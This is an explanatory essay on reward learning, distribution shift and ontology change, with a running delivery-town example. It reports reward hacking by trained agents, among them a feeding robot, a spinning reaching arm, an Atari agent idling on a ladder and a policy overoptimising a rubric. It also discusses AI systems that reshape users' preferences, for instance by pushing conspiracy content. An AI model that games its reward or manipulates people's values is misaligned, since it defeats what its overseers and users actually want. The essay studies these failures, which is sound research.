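The method's questions can only cover features on a list supplied in advance, and a language model classifies each feature as relevant or irrelevant. In the delivery town, the method would help if noise were on the list and the dispatcher's records had left its weight unclear. If the language model classified noise as irrelevant to deliveries, the planner would start with a strong prior that its weight was near zero, which would affect the questions it chose. The explanations have a similar drawback,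 because residents who are told to concentrate on noise may not mention other problems.

People may also be unable to judge what the system shows them. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study assistants that propose changes for a user to accept or reject, such as edits to a program. In their model, the probability of acceptance is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ[ΔV − ρ · g(d)])),

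where ΔV is the improvement in value to the user, g(d) the effort of evaluating a change of size d, ρ the weight of that effort for this user, and κ how sharply the user responds to the difference. A user may reject an excellent proposal because it is too large to check. A learner that ignores the effort term would take the rejection as evidence that the user dislikes the change.

To estimate ρ, the assistant sometimes has to make proposals that the user will probably reject. A tiny change reveals almost nothing because it takes hardly any effort to judge, and a huge change reveals little because the user will almost certainly reject it. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the most informative size of change is always one that the user is more likely to reject than accept. In their illustration, the user is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at a distance of 2,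 but the most informative proposal is at a distance of about 3, where the user accepts fewer than one in five. An assistant that tries only to get its proposals accepted will therefore learn too slowly how much its user can evaluate.

The result concerns the user's ability to evaluate proposals, not the user's values. In two small artificial tasks with simulated users, the resulting planner, which looks two steps ahead, did better than simpler methods when the difficulty of evaluation was the main obstacle. The delivery company could face the same obstacle if it proposed a complete redesign of its timetable. If residents voted the redesign down, the planner might infer that they disliked the new routes, when in fact they couldn't tell how the routes would affect their street. Votes on smaller proposals, one district at a time, would be easier to interpret.

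## When the learned function meets situations unlike its training data

A learned function can match every answer people give about familiar plans and still be badly wrong about unfamiliar ones. Suppose the delivery company has always scheduled one night run for every 400 parcels, so every plan that residents have compared has n = d/4, where n is a daily average and can be a fraction. The true utility of such a plan is d − 2(d/4) = 0.5d. A learner that learns Û = 0.5d therefore predicts residents' answers as well as U* does, both in training and on any comparisons the developers set aside for testing.

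The planner then has to choose between (8, 6) and (6, 1.5). Û scores them 4 and 3, so the planner picks the first. Their true utilities are −4 and 3, so the town ends up seven points worse off than if the planner had picked the second.

More comparisons of the same kind would not have prevented this. Every function of the form

U = 0.5d + b(d/4 − n)

fits the data perfectly, because the bracket is zero for every plan in it. The true function has b = 2 and Û has b = 0. With b = −1 the formula becomes 0.25d + n, which treats noise as a benefit, and that function fits too.

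### Shift from outside and shift from the optimiser

Some unfamiliar situations come from changes the planner didn't cause. A bridge closes, or a new housing estate opens on the edge of town, and the planner has to score plans that nobody has compared. How often such changes happen doesn't depend on where Û is wrong.

The optimiser also causes shift, and this kind does depend on Û's errors. Suppose the vans are already full by day and each night run delivers another 150 parcels. Every added run then raises Û by 0.75 and lowers U* by 0.5. The planner abandons the old ratio of parcels to night runs because doing so raises Û. Wang and colleagues describe the same shift in language models, where strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data and for which the score no longer tracks quality.

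Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart. A relationship that held among ordinary plans breaks down among the highest-scoring ones, so a harder search can make the true result worse. This differs from the optimiser's curse, in which the estimates can be right on average and the search merely favours plans that happen to be overestimated.

A small average error gives little protection against choosing a bad plan. Suppose the developers could check Û against U* on 1,000 plans, of which 999 have n = d/4 and d at most 7, and the last is (8, 6). Û is right about the 999 and wrong by 8 points about the last, so its average error is 0.008 points. If breakdowns left the company only one plan each morning, drawn at random, it would run the bad plan about once in three years. A planner free to choose among all 1,000 would run it every day, because Û gives it the highest score.

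In general, if no plan is more than C times as common under the optimised policy as in the test data, the average error under that policy is at most C times the average error in the test. Here the planner raises the frequency of (8, 6) from one in a thousand to certainty, so C is 1,000 and the limit is 1,000 × 0.008 = 8, which equals the full error. To limit the damage, developers need a small C as well as a small average error. This requires coverage, which means that the data must include the situations that the optimised policy will bring about.

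### Measuring coverage

Counting plans is too strict a measure for a learner that generalises. A learner that knows the weights on parcels and night runs can score a plan it has never seen. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed coverage for a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. What matters in their analysis is which differences between options the comparisons have tested. For each comparison, let z be the difference between the two options' features, written as a column of numbers. The matrix

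Σ = average of z zᵀ over all comparisons

records the directions in which the options differed. If x is the difference between two options that the planner is now considering, the error in the estimated gap between them is, with high probability, at most

C · √((k + log(1/δ)) / N) · √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x),

where k is the number of features, N the number of comparisons, δ the chance that the guarantee fails, and C a constant that depends on the range of the rewards. The first square root shrinks as data accumulate. The second measures how poorly the data cover the choice at hand, and more data of the same kind leave it unchanged.

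Suppose the delivery company occasionally breaks its habit. In 99 comparisons out of 100, the plans differ by 400 parcels and one night run, and in the other they differ only by one night run. The coverage factor is then about 1 for the usual comparison but about 40 for the choice between (8, 6) and (6, 1.5), because those plans differ by half the usual difference plus four more night runs. To estimate that gap as accurately as a usual one, the company would need 1,600 times as many comparisons in the same proportions. If it instead split its comparisons evenly between the two types, the factor would fall to 5.7, the same improvement as collecting 49 times the data. Under the company's original habit, the factor is infinite because no comparison isolates noise.

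Zhu and colleagues also constructed a case in which ordinary fitting fails at any sample size. Their example has four options, which can stand for timetables. Each timetable runs either by day or at night, with or without an extra stop. Running at night lowers a timetable's score by 1 point, and the extra stop raises it by 0.1. All but one of the comparisons are between the two night timetables. The other is between the night and day timetables without the extra stop.

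The person answering that last question has about a 27 per cent chance of getting it wrong. If they do, the best-fitting function treats night running as a benefit, and a planner that maximises it picks a night timetable, which is at least 1 point worse than the best option. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.1 points however many comparisons the learner has, because the construction allows only one informative answer. Real data sets are often similar, with millions of comparisons of ordinary options and a handful of unusual ones.

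A pessimistic learner succeeds on the same data. It scores each option against a reference option, using every set of weights that is plausible given the answers, and keeps the lowest score. With the plain day timetable as the reference, the night timetables score badly because their value depends on a single answer. The best option, the day timetable with the extra stop, appears in no comparison, but the learner can score it accurately because residents have compared the night timetables with and without that stop many times.

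The pessimistic learner's guarantee requires only that the data cover the best policy, not everything the planner might do. If the data don't cover the best policy, the learner still performs nearly as well as any policy they do cover. Zhu and colleagues show that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable, because in the worst case every method's loss grows in proportion to the coverage factor. They see the KL penalty in language model training as a rough form of pessimism.

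These results assume a complete list of features and a reward that is linear in them. For nonlinear rewards such as neural networks, the researchers' error bound contains a term that doesn't vanish with more data, and they leave open how to remove it.

### Features that go together in the data

In the delivery example, Û relied on parcels alone because parcels and noise always rose together. Researchers call a model's reliance on such accidental correlations causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion when it happens during reward learning.

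Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this problem in simulated robots. One robot had to reach a target with a jointed arm, another to feed a person with a spoon, and a third to scratch an itch on a person's arm. Each task came with a predefined reward function, which the researchers treated as the true one and used to label 52,326 comparisons of the robot's behaviour. They fitted a small neural network to the labels, then trained one policy on the network's scores and another on the true reward for comparison.

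| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned function scored the bad policy above the good one. The optimiser had found what the function rewarded, so weak optimisation doesn't explain the failures.

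The feeding robot's network learned from recorded behaviour in which the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from in front. It could therefore learn to reduce the signed distance, which keeps falling below zero once the spoon has passed the mouth, instead of the absolute distance, which starts rising again. Both measures rank the recorded attempts in almost the same way. When the robot optimised the learned function, it moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

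The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Faster movement was slightly correlated with higher reward in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This had little effect at ordinary speeds, but the policy reached speeds so far outside the data that the speed term outweighed everything else.

Removing features that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help the feeding robot, whose main error involved the distance to the mouth, which does affect the true reward. Deleting irrelevant inputs therefore isn't enough to solve the problem, and deleting too much is also harmful. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model, the robot carried the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, succeeding 4 per cent of the time. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded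 99 per cent of the time, so the reward model needed information that the policy could do without.

Errors in the answers also made the policies worse, even though the simulated person erred at the Bradley–Terry rate that the learner assumed. In theory such errors help, but only with unlimited data. Here, performance fell sharply while test accuracy stayed as high as before.

The researchers also measured how far the learned functions were from the true one, using EPIC distance, which ignores differences that can't affect the choice of policy. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on situations from the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on situations that the trained policies reached (0.707 against 0.598). Developers who chose between the networks using familiar data would have picked the one that was less accurate in the situations the policies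 reached.

A program generated all the preferences in this study, and the reward models were tiny by present standards, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the study shows that a reward model can be highly accurate on test data and still lead to nearly complete failure. Increasing the training data from 780 to 52,326 comparisons of the same kind raised the feeding robot's success rate from 5.7 to 60.3 per cent, but the scratching robot's only from 0 to 1.3 per cent.

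### Means learned as ends

A learned function may reward means as well as ends, for example, punctual vans as well as delivered parcels. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund and colleagues show that optimising such a function can produce the worst possible behaviour, even though it rewards steps that a person would take towards the goal.

Their three-state example fits the delivery town as follows. Large shipments of hospital supplies arrive on average once every 100 days. Loading one takes a day and loses the town 1 point, and delivering it the next day earns 100. The planner then waits for the next shipment. Always delivering therefore earns 99 points every 102 days, or 0.97 a day.

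Suppose Û is correct except that it gives a loaded van 5 points instead of −1. If the planner leaves the loaded van in the yard, Û gives it 5 points a day. If it delivers, it gets 105 points every 102 days, or 1.03 a day. It therefore never delivers, and the town loses 1 point a day forever, the lowest average possible in the example. Any reward above 0.99 for the loaded van has the same effect, even though a delivery is worth 100.

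The three-state example is sensitive because the planner can't return to the high-reward state very often but can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues prove that under these conditions even a slight mixture of means and ends is enough to cause failure. They define the mixture using a state's value, which is the total future reward that the best policy would earn from there, relative to its long-run average. With the numbers above, the tipping point is about 2.03 per cent value, so a function that is 98 per cent true reward and 2 per cent value is just below it.

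Ordinary reward learning can produce a much stronger mixture of reward and value. Suppose a person compares two short recordings, judging them by both what happens in them and what is likely to follow. The usual learning method treats the person's choice as if it depended only on the rewards within each recording. If the recordings show single steps and together connect all the states, the method will learn the value function itself, plus a constant, given unlimited data. Longer recordings give a mixture of reward and value.

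A loaded van had a high value in the data because someone always drove it away. The planner's own policy makes that untrue, so the optimiser causes the shift even if nothing else changes. A learner that modelled people's expectations about the future could try to separate means from ends, but Marklund and colleagues think perfect separation may be too difficult. Their result about reward learning holds for environments in general, but they prove only for the three-state example that mixing means and ends leads to the worst behaviour. They also expect their exact definition of this mixture to be too strict for real systems.

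Experiments with Atari games support the general idea. Christiano and others observed in 2017 that learned reward functions can express anticipated reward. In 2018 Ibarz and others trained agents on several games with such functions. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* had to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned function gave a high score near the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung and never finished the level. Ibarz and others titled their video of this *Hacking a trained reward model*. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward without catching him.

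### Rewards tied to one environment

A function that rewards the means to a goal can also work well until the world changes. Suppose the dispatcher always sends vans to the northern districts over the river bridge because it is the fastest route, and the learner infers that crossing the bridge is good. The resulting plans are as good as those based on the true function until the city lowers the speed limit on the bridge and the ring road becomes faster. Û still gives the bridge route a higher score, even though the ring road is now better according to U*.

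Perfect performance in the old environment is therefore no evidence that the reward will transfer to a new one. For example, Knox and others (2024), whose result Marklund and colleagues discuss, note that using an action's advantage as the reward leads to the same best policies as the true reward. The advantage is the action's value minus that of the best action available, so it is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. But advantages depend on the environment in which they were calculated. In the delivery town, they would continue to penalise the ring road after the speed limit changed. Even in the original environment, agents performed poorly in a set of test tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

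Designers could let Û score only where parcels end up, not which actions the planner takes, so that it could no longer contain an instruction to take the bridge. If they also let it score the positions of vans, it could still reward being on the bridge. This kind of restriction helps only if it excludes the means and keeps the end, and designers have to know which is which. As with the quieter vans, records from the changed environment would help, because once the dispatcher switched to the ring road, they would show that she never cared about the bridge.

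### When the reward is right and the policy is wrong

A system can also fail in new situations even when its reward function is correct. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. As *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* describes, agents can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

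Tien and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from their own subject, reward misidentification, by whether the true reward was present in training. In CoinRun, the policy was trained on the true reward but still learned the wrong goal. In the feeding task, the learned reward function was wrong, and the policy did what that function rewarded. The two failures can look identical from outside because both arise when features that usually occur together stop occurring together.

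The distinction matters for ambitious value learning because the proposed AI uses Û to make every choice. If Û is correct and the AI predicts the results of its plans accurately, it will notice that running to the right no longer leads to the coin. A policy that learned only from rewards in training and no longer has access to them can't make that correction. More human comparisons wouldn't help it, since its reward was already right. It needs training levels with the coin in different places.

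### Recent tests of reward models

Current reward models are far larger than the networks in the robot study, and researchers have begun to test them on deliberately altered inputs. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take in images and text and which developers use to score robots. The researchers kept the robot's behaviour the same and changed only the wording of the task, by replacing words, rearranging sentences, or switching between describing the robot's action and describing its goal.

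Many general-purpose models changed their scores substantially. Models trained specifically to judge robot behaviour were much steadier, and the researchers concluded that size alone doesn't ensure stability. Some models were accurate on average but changed their verdict when the wording changed, while others gave the same wrong verdict every time. A developer who measures only accuracy or only stability can easily miss a problem with the other.

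Rewording is a mild change because it wouldn't alter a person's answer. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests harder cases. The researchers take pairs of responses that a language reward model ranks correctly, then use the model's gradients to search for word changes that keep the meaning but reverse the ranking. One set of altered inputs reversed 92.5 per cent of the correct rankings, but other researchers had deliberately poisoned that model, so the figure isn't typical. The test resembles optimisation more than ordinary use because it actively searches for errors. A policy in training has a similar incentive to find them, although it usually can't follow the reward model's gradients word by word.

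*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the damage over the course of training. Its reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader applies to each response, so the results bear only indirectly on learned reward functions. The researchers trained a language model on medical questions and tested it on a different, harder set. At first the training score and the true score on the new questions rose together. The true score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training score kept rising, reaching 72 per cent. In a similar experiment with science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

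This is the overoptimisation curve that Gao and colleagues found for learned reward models, but with a different kind of reward and test questions from a different source. The researchers report that the damage was greatest on unfamiliar questions. However, the reported gap between the two scores implies that the true medical score fell by only about three points, so the more serious loss was the 360 steps in which the apparent progress was not real.

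The error rate on unfamiliar inputs depends on how unfamiliar they are and on whether an optimiser has selected them, so no single rate could cover every case. These measurements show that the problem persists in much larger models than those of 2022.

### Fresh feedback on new behaviour

The most direct remedy is to ask people about what the new policy would do. In the delivery town, residents could compare (8, 6) with (6, 1.5) before the planner runs either. If U* is right, a resident picks the quieter plan 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent if Û is right. Each choice of the quieter plan therefore multiplies the odds of U* against Û by about 3.7, and four such choices raise even odds to about 190 to 1.

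Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing comparisons whose differences the existing data cover worst. That would lead the company to ask about noise before the planner proposed a noisy plan. The method works only for features on the learner's list. Feedback on the policy's proposals can uncover problems that nobody had listed, if people notice them.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues updated their reward model while the policy was still learning. People compared samples of the policy's behaviour, and the reward model trained on their answers. A fixed reward model is not updated this way, so the policy can keep exploiting the same error until training ends.

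One experiment suggests that updating isn't always enough. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues took ten samples of behaviour from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the older data, and then trained both the reward model and the policy further. At the end, the reward model had a very low test error but still rewarded the wrong things. The researchers call this a preliminary exploration, and a different schedule or better-chosen comparisons might have worked better. But the result is understandable, because each round corrects the errors that the current policy exposes, and the next policy may expose others. If the delivery planner learns about noise and then saves time by leaving parcels in stairwells, residents have to notice that too.

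### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system could instead detect when it is outside its data and then refuse, ask, or fall back on a familiar plan. In the delivery example, a detector could flag every plan in which n isn't close to d/4. It would stop (8, 6), which has four more night runs than the old ratio allows, and let (6, 1.5) through. But it would also stop (8, 0), which has 800 parcels and no night runs and, at 8 points, is better than both.

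Pessimism can be more selective because it depends on what the uncertainty implies for each plan. Suppose the designers know that residents don't enjoy noise and that b is between 0 and 3. By the formula 0.5d + b(d/4 − n), the plan (8, 6) is then worth between −8 and 4 points, (6, 1.5) exactly 3, and (8, 0) between 4 and 10. A planner that ranks plans by their lowest possible value picks (8, 0) if the company can run it, and (6, 1.5) otherwise. The improvement comes from knowing that b isn't negative, which the designers couldn't have learned from the comparisons alone.

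With neural networks, the detector usually has to be a learned model too, and an optimiser can exploit its mistakes. Tien and colleagues trained a network to distinguish behaviour in the reward model's data from behaviour that policies produced under optimisation. They then subtracted a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour from the learned reward, trying four penalty strengths. None solved the problem, and performance became worse because the policy could now exploit errors in either network. The researchers did not update the detector once training began, and they still think some other form of penalty could succeed.

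A detector also can't flag a difference that its inputs don't record. If the reward model's input doesn't include the food on the spoon, the detector will rate a spoonful of food and an empty spoon as equally familiar.

### Varied training data

Developers can also try to collect data in which the important features vary separately. This is why splitting the company's questions evenly was worth as much as 49 times the data. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots that learns from several kinds of comparison between recordings, provides some practical evidence. When its developers removed one kind at a time, the model did worse each time on two collections of recordings that it had not trained on. Removing trajectory rewinding, which runs part of a recording backwards, caused the largest drop and left the model much less able to tell success from failure.

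This kind of variety takes little effort to produce because developers can generate it from existing recordings. In most recordings of successful work, later moments are better, so a model could score well by tracking how much time has passed. Reversing a recording also breaks this correlation. In the same project's tests on unfamiliar data, the 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of another robot reward model performed about equally well, which agrees with the finding on reworded tasks that size alone doesn't fix the problem.

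Untargeted variety in the training data may still miss the correlation that matters. Tien and colleagues deliberately diversified their data by adding different amounts of random error to an expert policy. The feeding robot therefore spilled food and missed the mouth in many ways, but it hardly ever did so from behind the person's head. To include that case, someone would have had to suspect that the direction of approach mattered, or see what the optimised robot did and add it to the data afterwards.

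## When the concepts or the people's values themselves change

Fresh feedback and varied data can teach the delivery planner about plans it has never scored. Both remedies work only if the planner can describe a new plan in the terms Û uses, and if residents still want what they wanted when they answered. But the planner may rebuild its model of the town so that nothing in the new model corresponds to n. What residents want may also change, and then even a perfect record of their answers describes only what they used to want.

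### When the model of the world changes

An agent's ontology is its model of the states its environment can be in and how actions change them. If a utility function assigns numbers to those states and the agent then adopts a better model, the function is not defined on the new model's states. An early formal treatment, de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a set temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

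Designers could avoid the problem by defining utility over sensor readings, which don't depend on the model. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the environment itself, and an agent could manipulate its readings. He proposes instead to translate the function. Each model has a finite set of states, a rule for how actions change them, and a probability for each sensor reading in each state. A mapping φ gives, for every state s of the new model, a probability for each state r of the old one. The new utility function is then

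U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) · U₀(r).

De Blanc finds φ together with a mapping in the other direction, looking for the pair that best lets each model simulate the other. With a good pair, translating a state into the other model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back matches the first model's prediction. The pair also has to preserve the predicted sensor readings. The search minimises the total KL divergence between the two sets of predictions.

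De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or at neither. It then learns that there are five cells. The best mapping from ten runs of the search was, in rounded numbers:

| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
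|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent wants to stand at the right-hand end, and that goal carries over exactly to the new cells. A goal of standing in the third cell would not, because the new middle cell resembles two old cells equally and so would get half a point. The search that matches new cells to old ones does not use the utility function, so the half point reflects how the cells connect, not how much anyone values standing there.

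Suppose the delivery planner's old model recorded each run as day or night, and its new one records the hour. If a 5:30 a.m. run resembles both kinds equally, the mapping gives it a penalty of 1 point, halfway between 0 for day and 2 for night. But comparing two models of traffic can't reveal whether residents are already awake by then or hate losing their last hour of sleep.

The company could ask them, but people don't always have an answer ready. The LessWrong forum's reference entry *ontology identification* describes an AI that turns as much matter as possible into diamond. Programmers who knew about atoms but not nuclei might define diamond as carbon atoms that each bond to four others. Once the AI discovers neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but is heavier, counts as carbon. The entry compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees,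 which have some of the mental abilities of people but lack others. In such cases, choosing how to translate the original utility function into new concepts also means deciding a question of value that the function didn't address.

### Reading a network that keeps changing

A learned Û faces the problem sooner if it reads the AI's internal state. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, another version of the same entry, points out that designers may know exactly what a diamond is and still not know how to find its representation in the AI's model. The AI would probably discover a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics.

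Experiments with probes show how quickly this can happen. A probe is a small model trained to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that probes lost performance when developers fine-tuned the underlying model, but that retraining the probes recovered most of it. The information had usually survived in a different form. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps. The researchers could realign them with the changed network, but they also describe a separate failure in which training erases the information itself, so new probes fail too.

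No translation between ontologies can restore information that the first one lacks. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear translation as a linear map that converts one ontology's features into another's, so none exists if the first ontology gives identical features to two situations that the second distinguishes. If the planner's new network treats an idling van and a parked one as the same, Û can't recover the difference in noise from the network's features.

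Continued training on old examples can keep a learned reward usable. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) studied agents that learn several tasks in turn, with a reward predictor that reads the agent's internal model. On the task that the agents always forgot how to do, the predictor distinguished success from failure about as well at the end as it had originally (0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times as well in three runs), although the internal representation had drifted. The researchers had expected the predictor to forget earlier tasks. The result depended on replaying old experiences during later training. Without replay, new learning completely overwrote the representation.

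Replay works here because the old experiences come with rewards that are still correct. Replay would keep the planner's score for an ordinary night run stable, but the old examples don't include a score for the run at half past five.

The entry on diamonds suggests that an uncertain AI should ask its programmers. But "programmer" is also a term in the old ontology, so the AI may no longer be able to identify them. Another suggestion is to restrict the AI to models in which people can find and inspect the categories. Designers could then write a program that recognises diamond by its structure and run it again whenever the model changes. The program would have to succeed every time, including on models nobody has seen.

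Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent's concept is guaranteed to be translatable into another's. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and whose concepts each explain everything the parts have in common. The first agent's concept is guaranteed to be a function of the second's only if either part alone is enough to determine that first concept. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately such a concept. Any sizeable portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and once it is known, distant portions reveal almost nothing more about each other.

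That helps de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent, and the theorem tolerates small errors. But Wentworth and Lorell note that such concepts don't always exist, and somebody still has to find the matching concept in the new model. "Too much noise at night" is a less promising candidate than temperature, because one street's tolerance doesn't determine another's.

### Simulated lives and different people

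Shah's idealised learner can observe people in simulated lives with false memories. In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, Wei Dai objected that the simulated people also face a distribution shift. Someone with different life experiences becomes a different person with different values, so the simulations can't reveal one complete and consistent utility function.

Suppose residents now put a weight of 2 on each night run, but would put a weight of only 0.5 on it after a year of night runs. The day plan (5, 0) scores 5 with either weight. The night plan (8, 4) scores 0 with the first weight and 6 with the second. If the learner averages the weights over simulated lives, its choice depends on which lives it simulates. It picks the night plan if more than five-sixths of them include a year of night runs. Running more simulations makes the average more precise, but doesn't determine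 what that proportion should be.

Shah replied that the learner could start from the present person, treating their real memories and everything else up to now as part of who they are. It would add simulated experiences only from today onwards. This excludes imaginary childhoods but still leaves two possible futures for the town, one with each weight. Shah accepted that values may remain underdetermined from the present onwards, and that some people find the present an arbitrary starting point. He also thought that if different experiences produce people with different values, the objection would defeat any plan for an AI to optimise an expected utility, not only ambitious value learning.

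Dai was less pessimistic and proposed learning in two stages. The AI would first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values. They might want a safe place to think and talk, with the AI's help but without strong pressure from it. The AI would then predict the lives that fit this description and learn the full utility function only from those. Residents might choose a month's trial of night runs, with reliable information about its effects on sleep and a right to stop. The AI would then ignore the weight they would reach after a year of noise they were never asked about.

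Shah saw this as value learning with a built-in assumption that people may be mistaken about anything except how they want their lives to go. That assumption could also be wrong, since people may say they want freedom from manipulation when they would be better off letting the AI argue with them about their values. Dai agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go, and said he wanted that freedom only because he didn't know how to let an AI influence him safely. Shah thought the learned utility function might still be close enough to the true one for a great future. Neither explained what the AI should do if the lives a person would choose led to different values.

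### Which self judges the result

Dai's objection concerns what a learner can find out. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the AI already knows every reward function a person might have and how its actions would change them. The paper models this as a dynamic reward Markov decision process, in which each action can change both the state of the world and the person's reward function. A case is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to all the reward functions the person could come to have.

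In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, but once he has become a believer he wants to see them all the time. The delivery town can have the same structure. Each week, the planner runs either the day plan or the night plan. A week of night runs lowers residents' weight on noise from 2 to 0.5, and a week of day runs restores it. Residents start at 2, and the day plan counts as inaction because it is what the company already did. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which would lead to these choices over ten weeks:

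| Objective | Who judges each week | Plan chosen | General weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Residents as they are that week | Night (54 points to 50) | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Residents as they are at the end | Night (60 to 50) | Ignores what people wanted before the change |
| Initial reward | Residents as they were at the start | Day | Can lock in old values |
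| Natural shifts | Residents as they would have been under inaction | Day | Gives up on improving people's values beyond their natural course |
| Constrained real-time | Residents as they are, with no influence allowed | Day | Forbids good influence as well as bad |
| Myopic reward | Residents as they are, one week at a time | Day | Misses later effects and can still reward influence |
| Privileged reward | A version of residents that the designers choose | Night if the weight is below 0.75 | Somebody has to choose |
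| ParetoUD | Every possible version, each with a veto | Day | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction according to every reward function. Of the remaining policies, it excludes any for which another is better for some versions of the person and worse for none. ParetoUD would allow the plan (8, 1), if the company could run it, because that plan scores 6 with the higher weight and 7.5 with the lower one.

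Several objectives protect residents here, but whether this counts as protection depends on why the residents' preferences change. Suppose residents dislike night runs only because they wrongly believe the vans carry dangerous waste, and a week's experience corrects the belief. The numbers are the same, but many people would now think the residents' later judgement should count. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a case sometimes can't determine which objective is right.

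Judging everything by the initial reward function doesn't remove the incentive to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that optimises his initial reward function pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that learning a reward model once and then optimising it can amount to using the initial reward. The simplest form of ambitious value learning also learns first and optimises afterwards. If the company had surveyed residents while they were used to night runs, Û would contain the weight of 0.5. If a strike then gave the town a quiet week, residents would want the day plan, but the planner would restart the night runs. Periodic surveys might not help, since residents who had got used to the noise again would approve of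 it.

A shorter planning horizon can remove some incentives for influence. In the town, the real-time objective favours the night plan only if the horizon is longer than six weeks, because the plan loses 5 points in the first week and gains 1 in each later week. But a longer horizon helps with clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately but loses a recommender system its users' trust later. Carroll and colleagues found no horizon that removes all such incentives.

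This problem would remain even if the learning process were unriggable, because the agent changes the people themselves, and an accurate learner would record that change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population, whose values can also shift between generations or after abrupt changes in circumstances.

### How much people's answers change

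*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in moral judgements when no AI was trying to cause them. The researchers asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which appeared in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated question 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

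These reversals could occur without any change in values. A person with a fixed utility function who errs at the Bradley–Terry rate would give the less usual answer 6 per cent of the time when the options differ by about 2.8 points, and 20 per cent of the time when they differ by about 1.4. The models fitted to each participant's answers in each session are better evidence of change. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, and random error at a constant rate would not produce that pattern.

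It is still unclear how much of the change a learner should follow. Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients, which could reflect a considered judgement or boredom. Others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues found that models predicted unstable participants less accurately, and that the errors for these participants grew over time. They conclude that choices alone don't reveal how and why people change their minds.

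The survey itself may also change people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. People also often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to govern how AI systems influence preferences over time, with limits on manipulation and with changes that people endorse on reflection. Designers would still have to decide which changes count as manipulation, the judgement that Carroll and colleagues found hard to avoid.

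### Whether there is a fixed function to learn

Shah warned that a shift could make the learned function "invalid", but he may have meant only that Û would be mistaken in the new situation. He holds that there is in principle a best way to make even the hardest judgements about values, though it need not be independent of people's own judgement. Changing preferences don't refute this, because his utility function can depend on the whole history. A fixed function could subtract 2 points for a night run while residents are unused to the noise and 0.5 once they have adapted. This is the real-time objective, and the final and initial objectives are also fixed functions of history.

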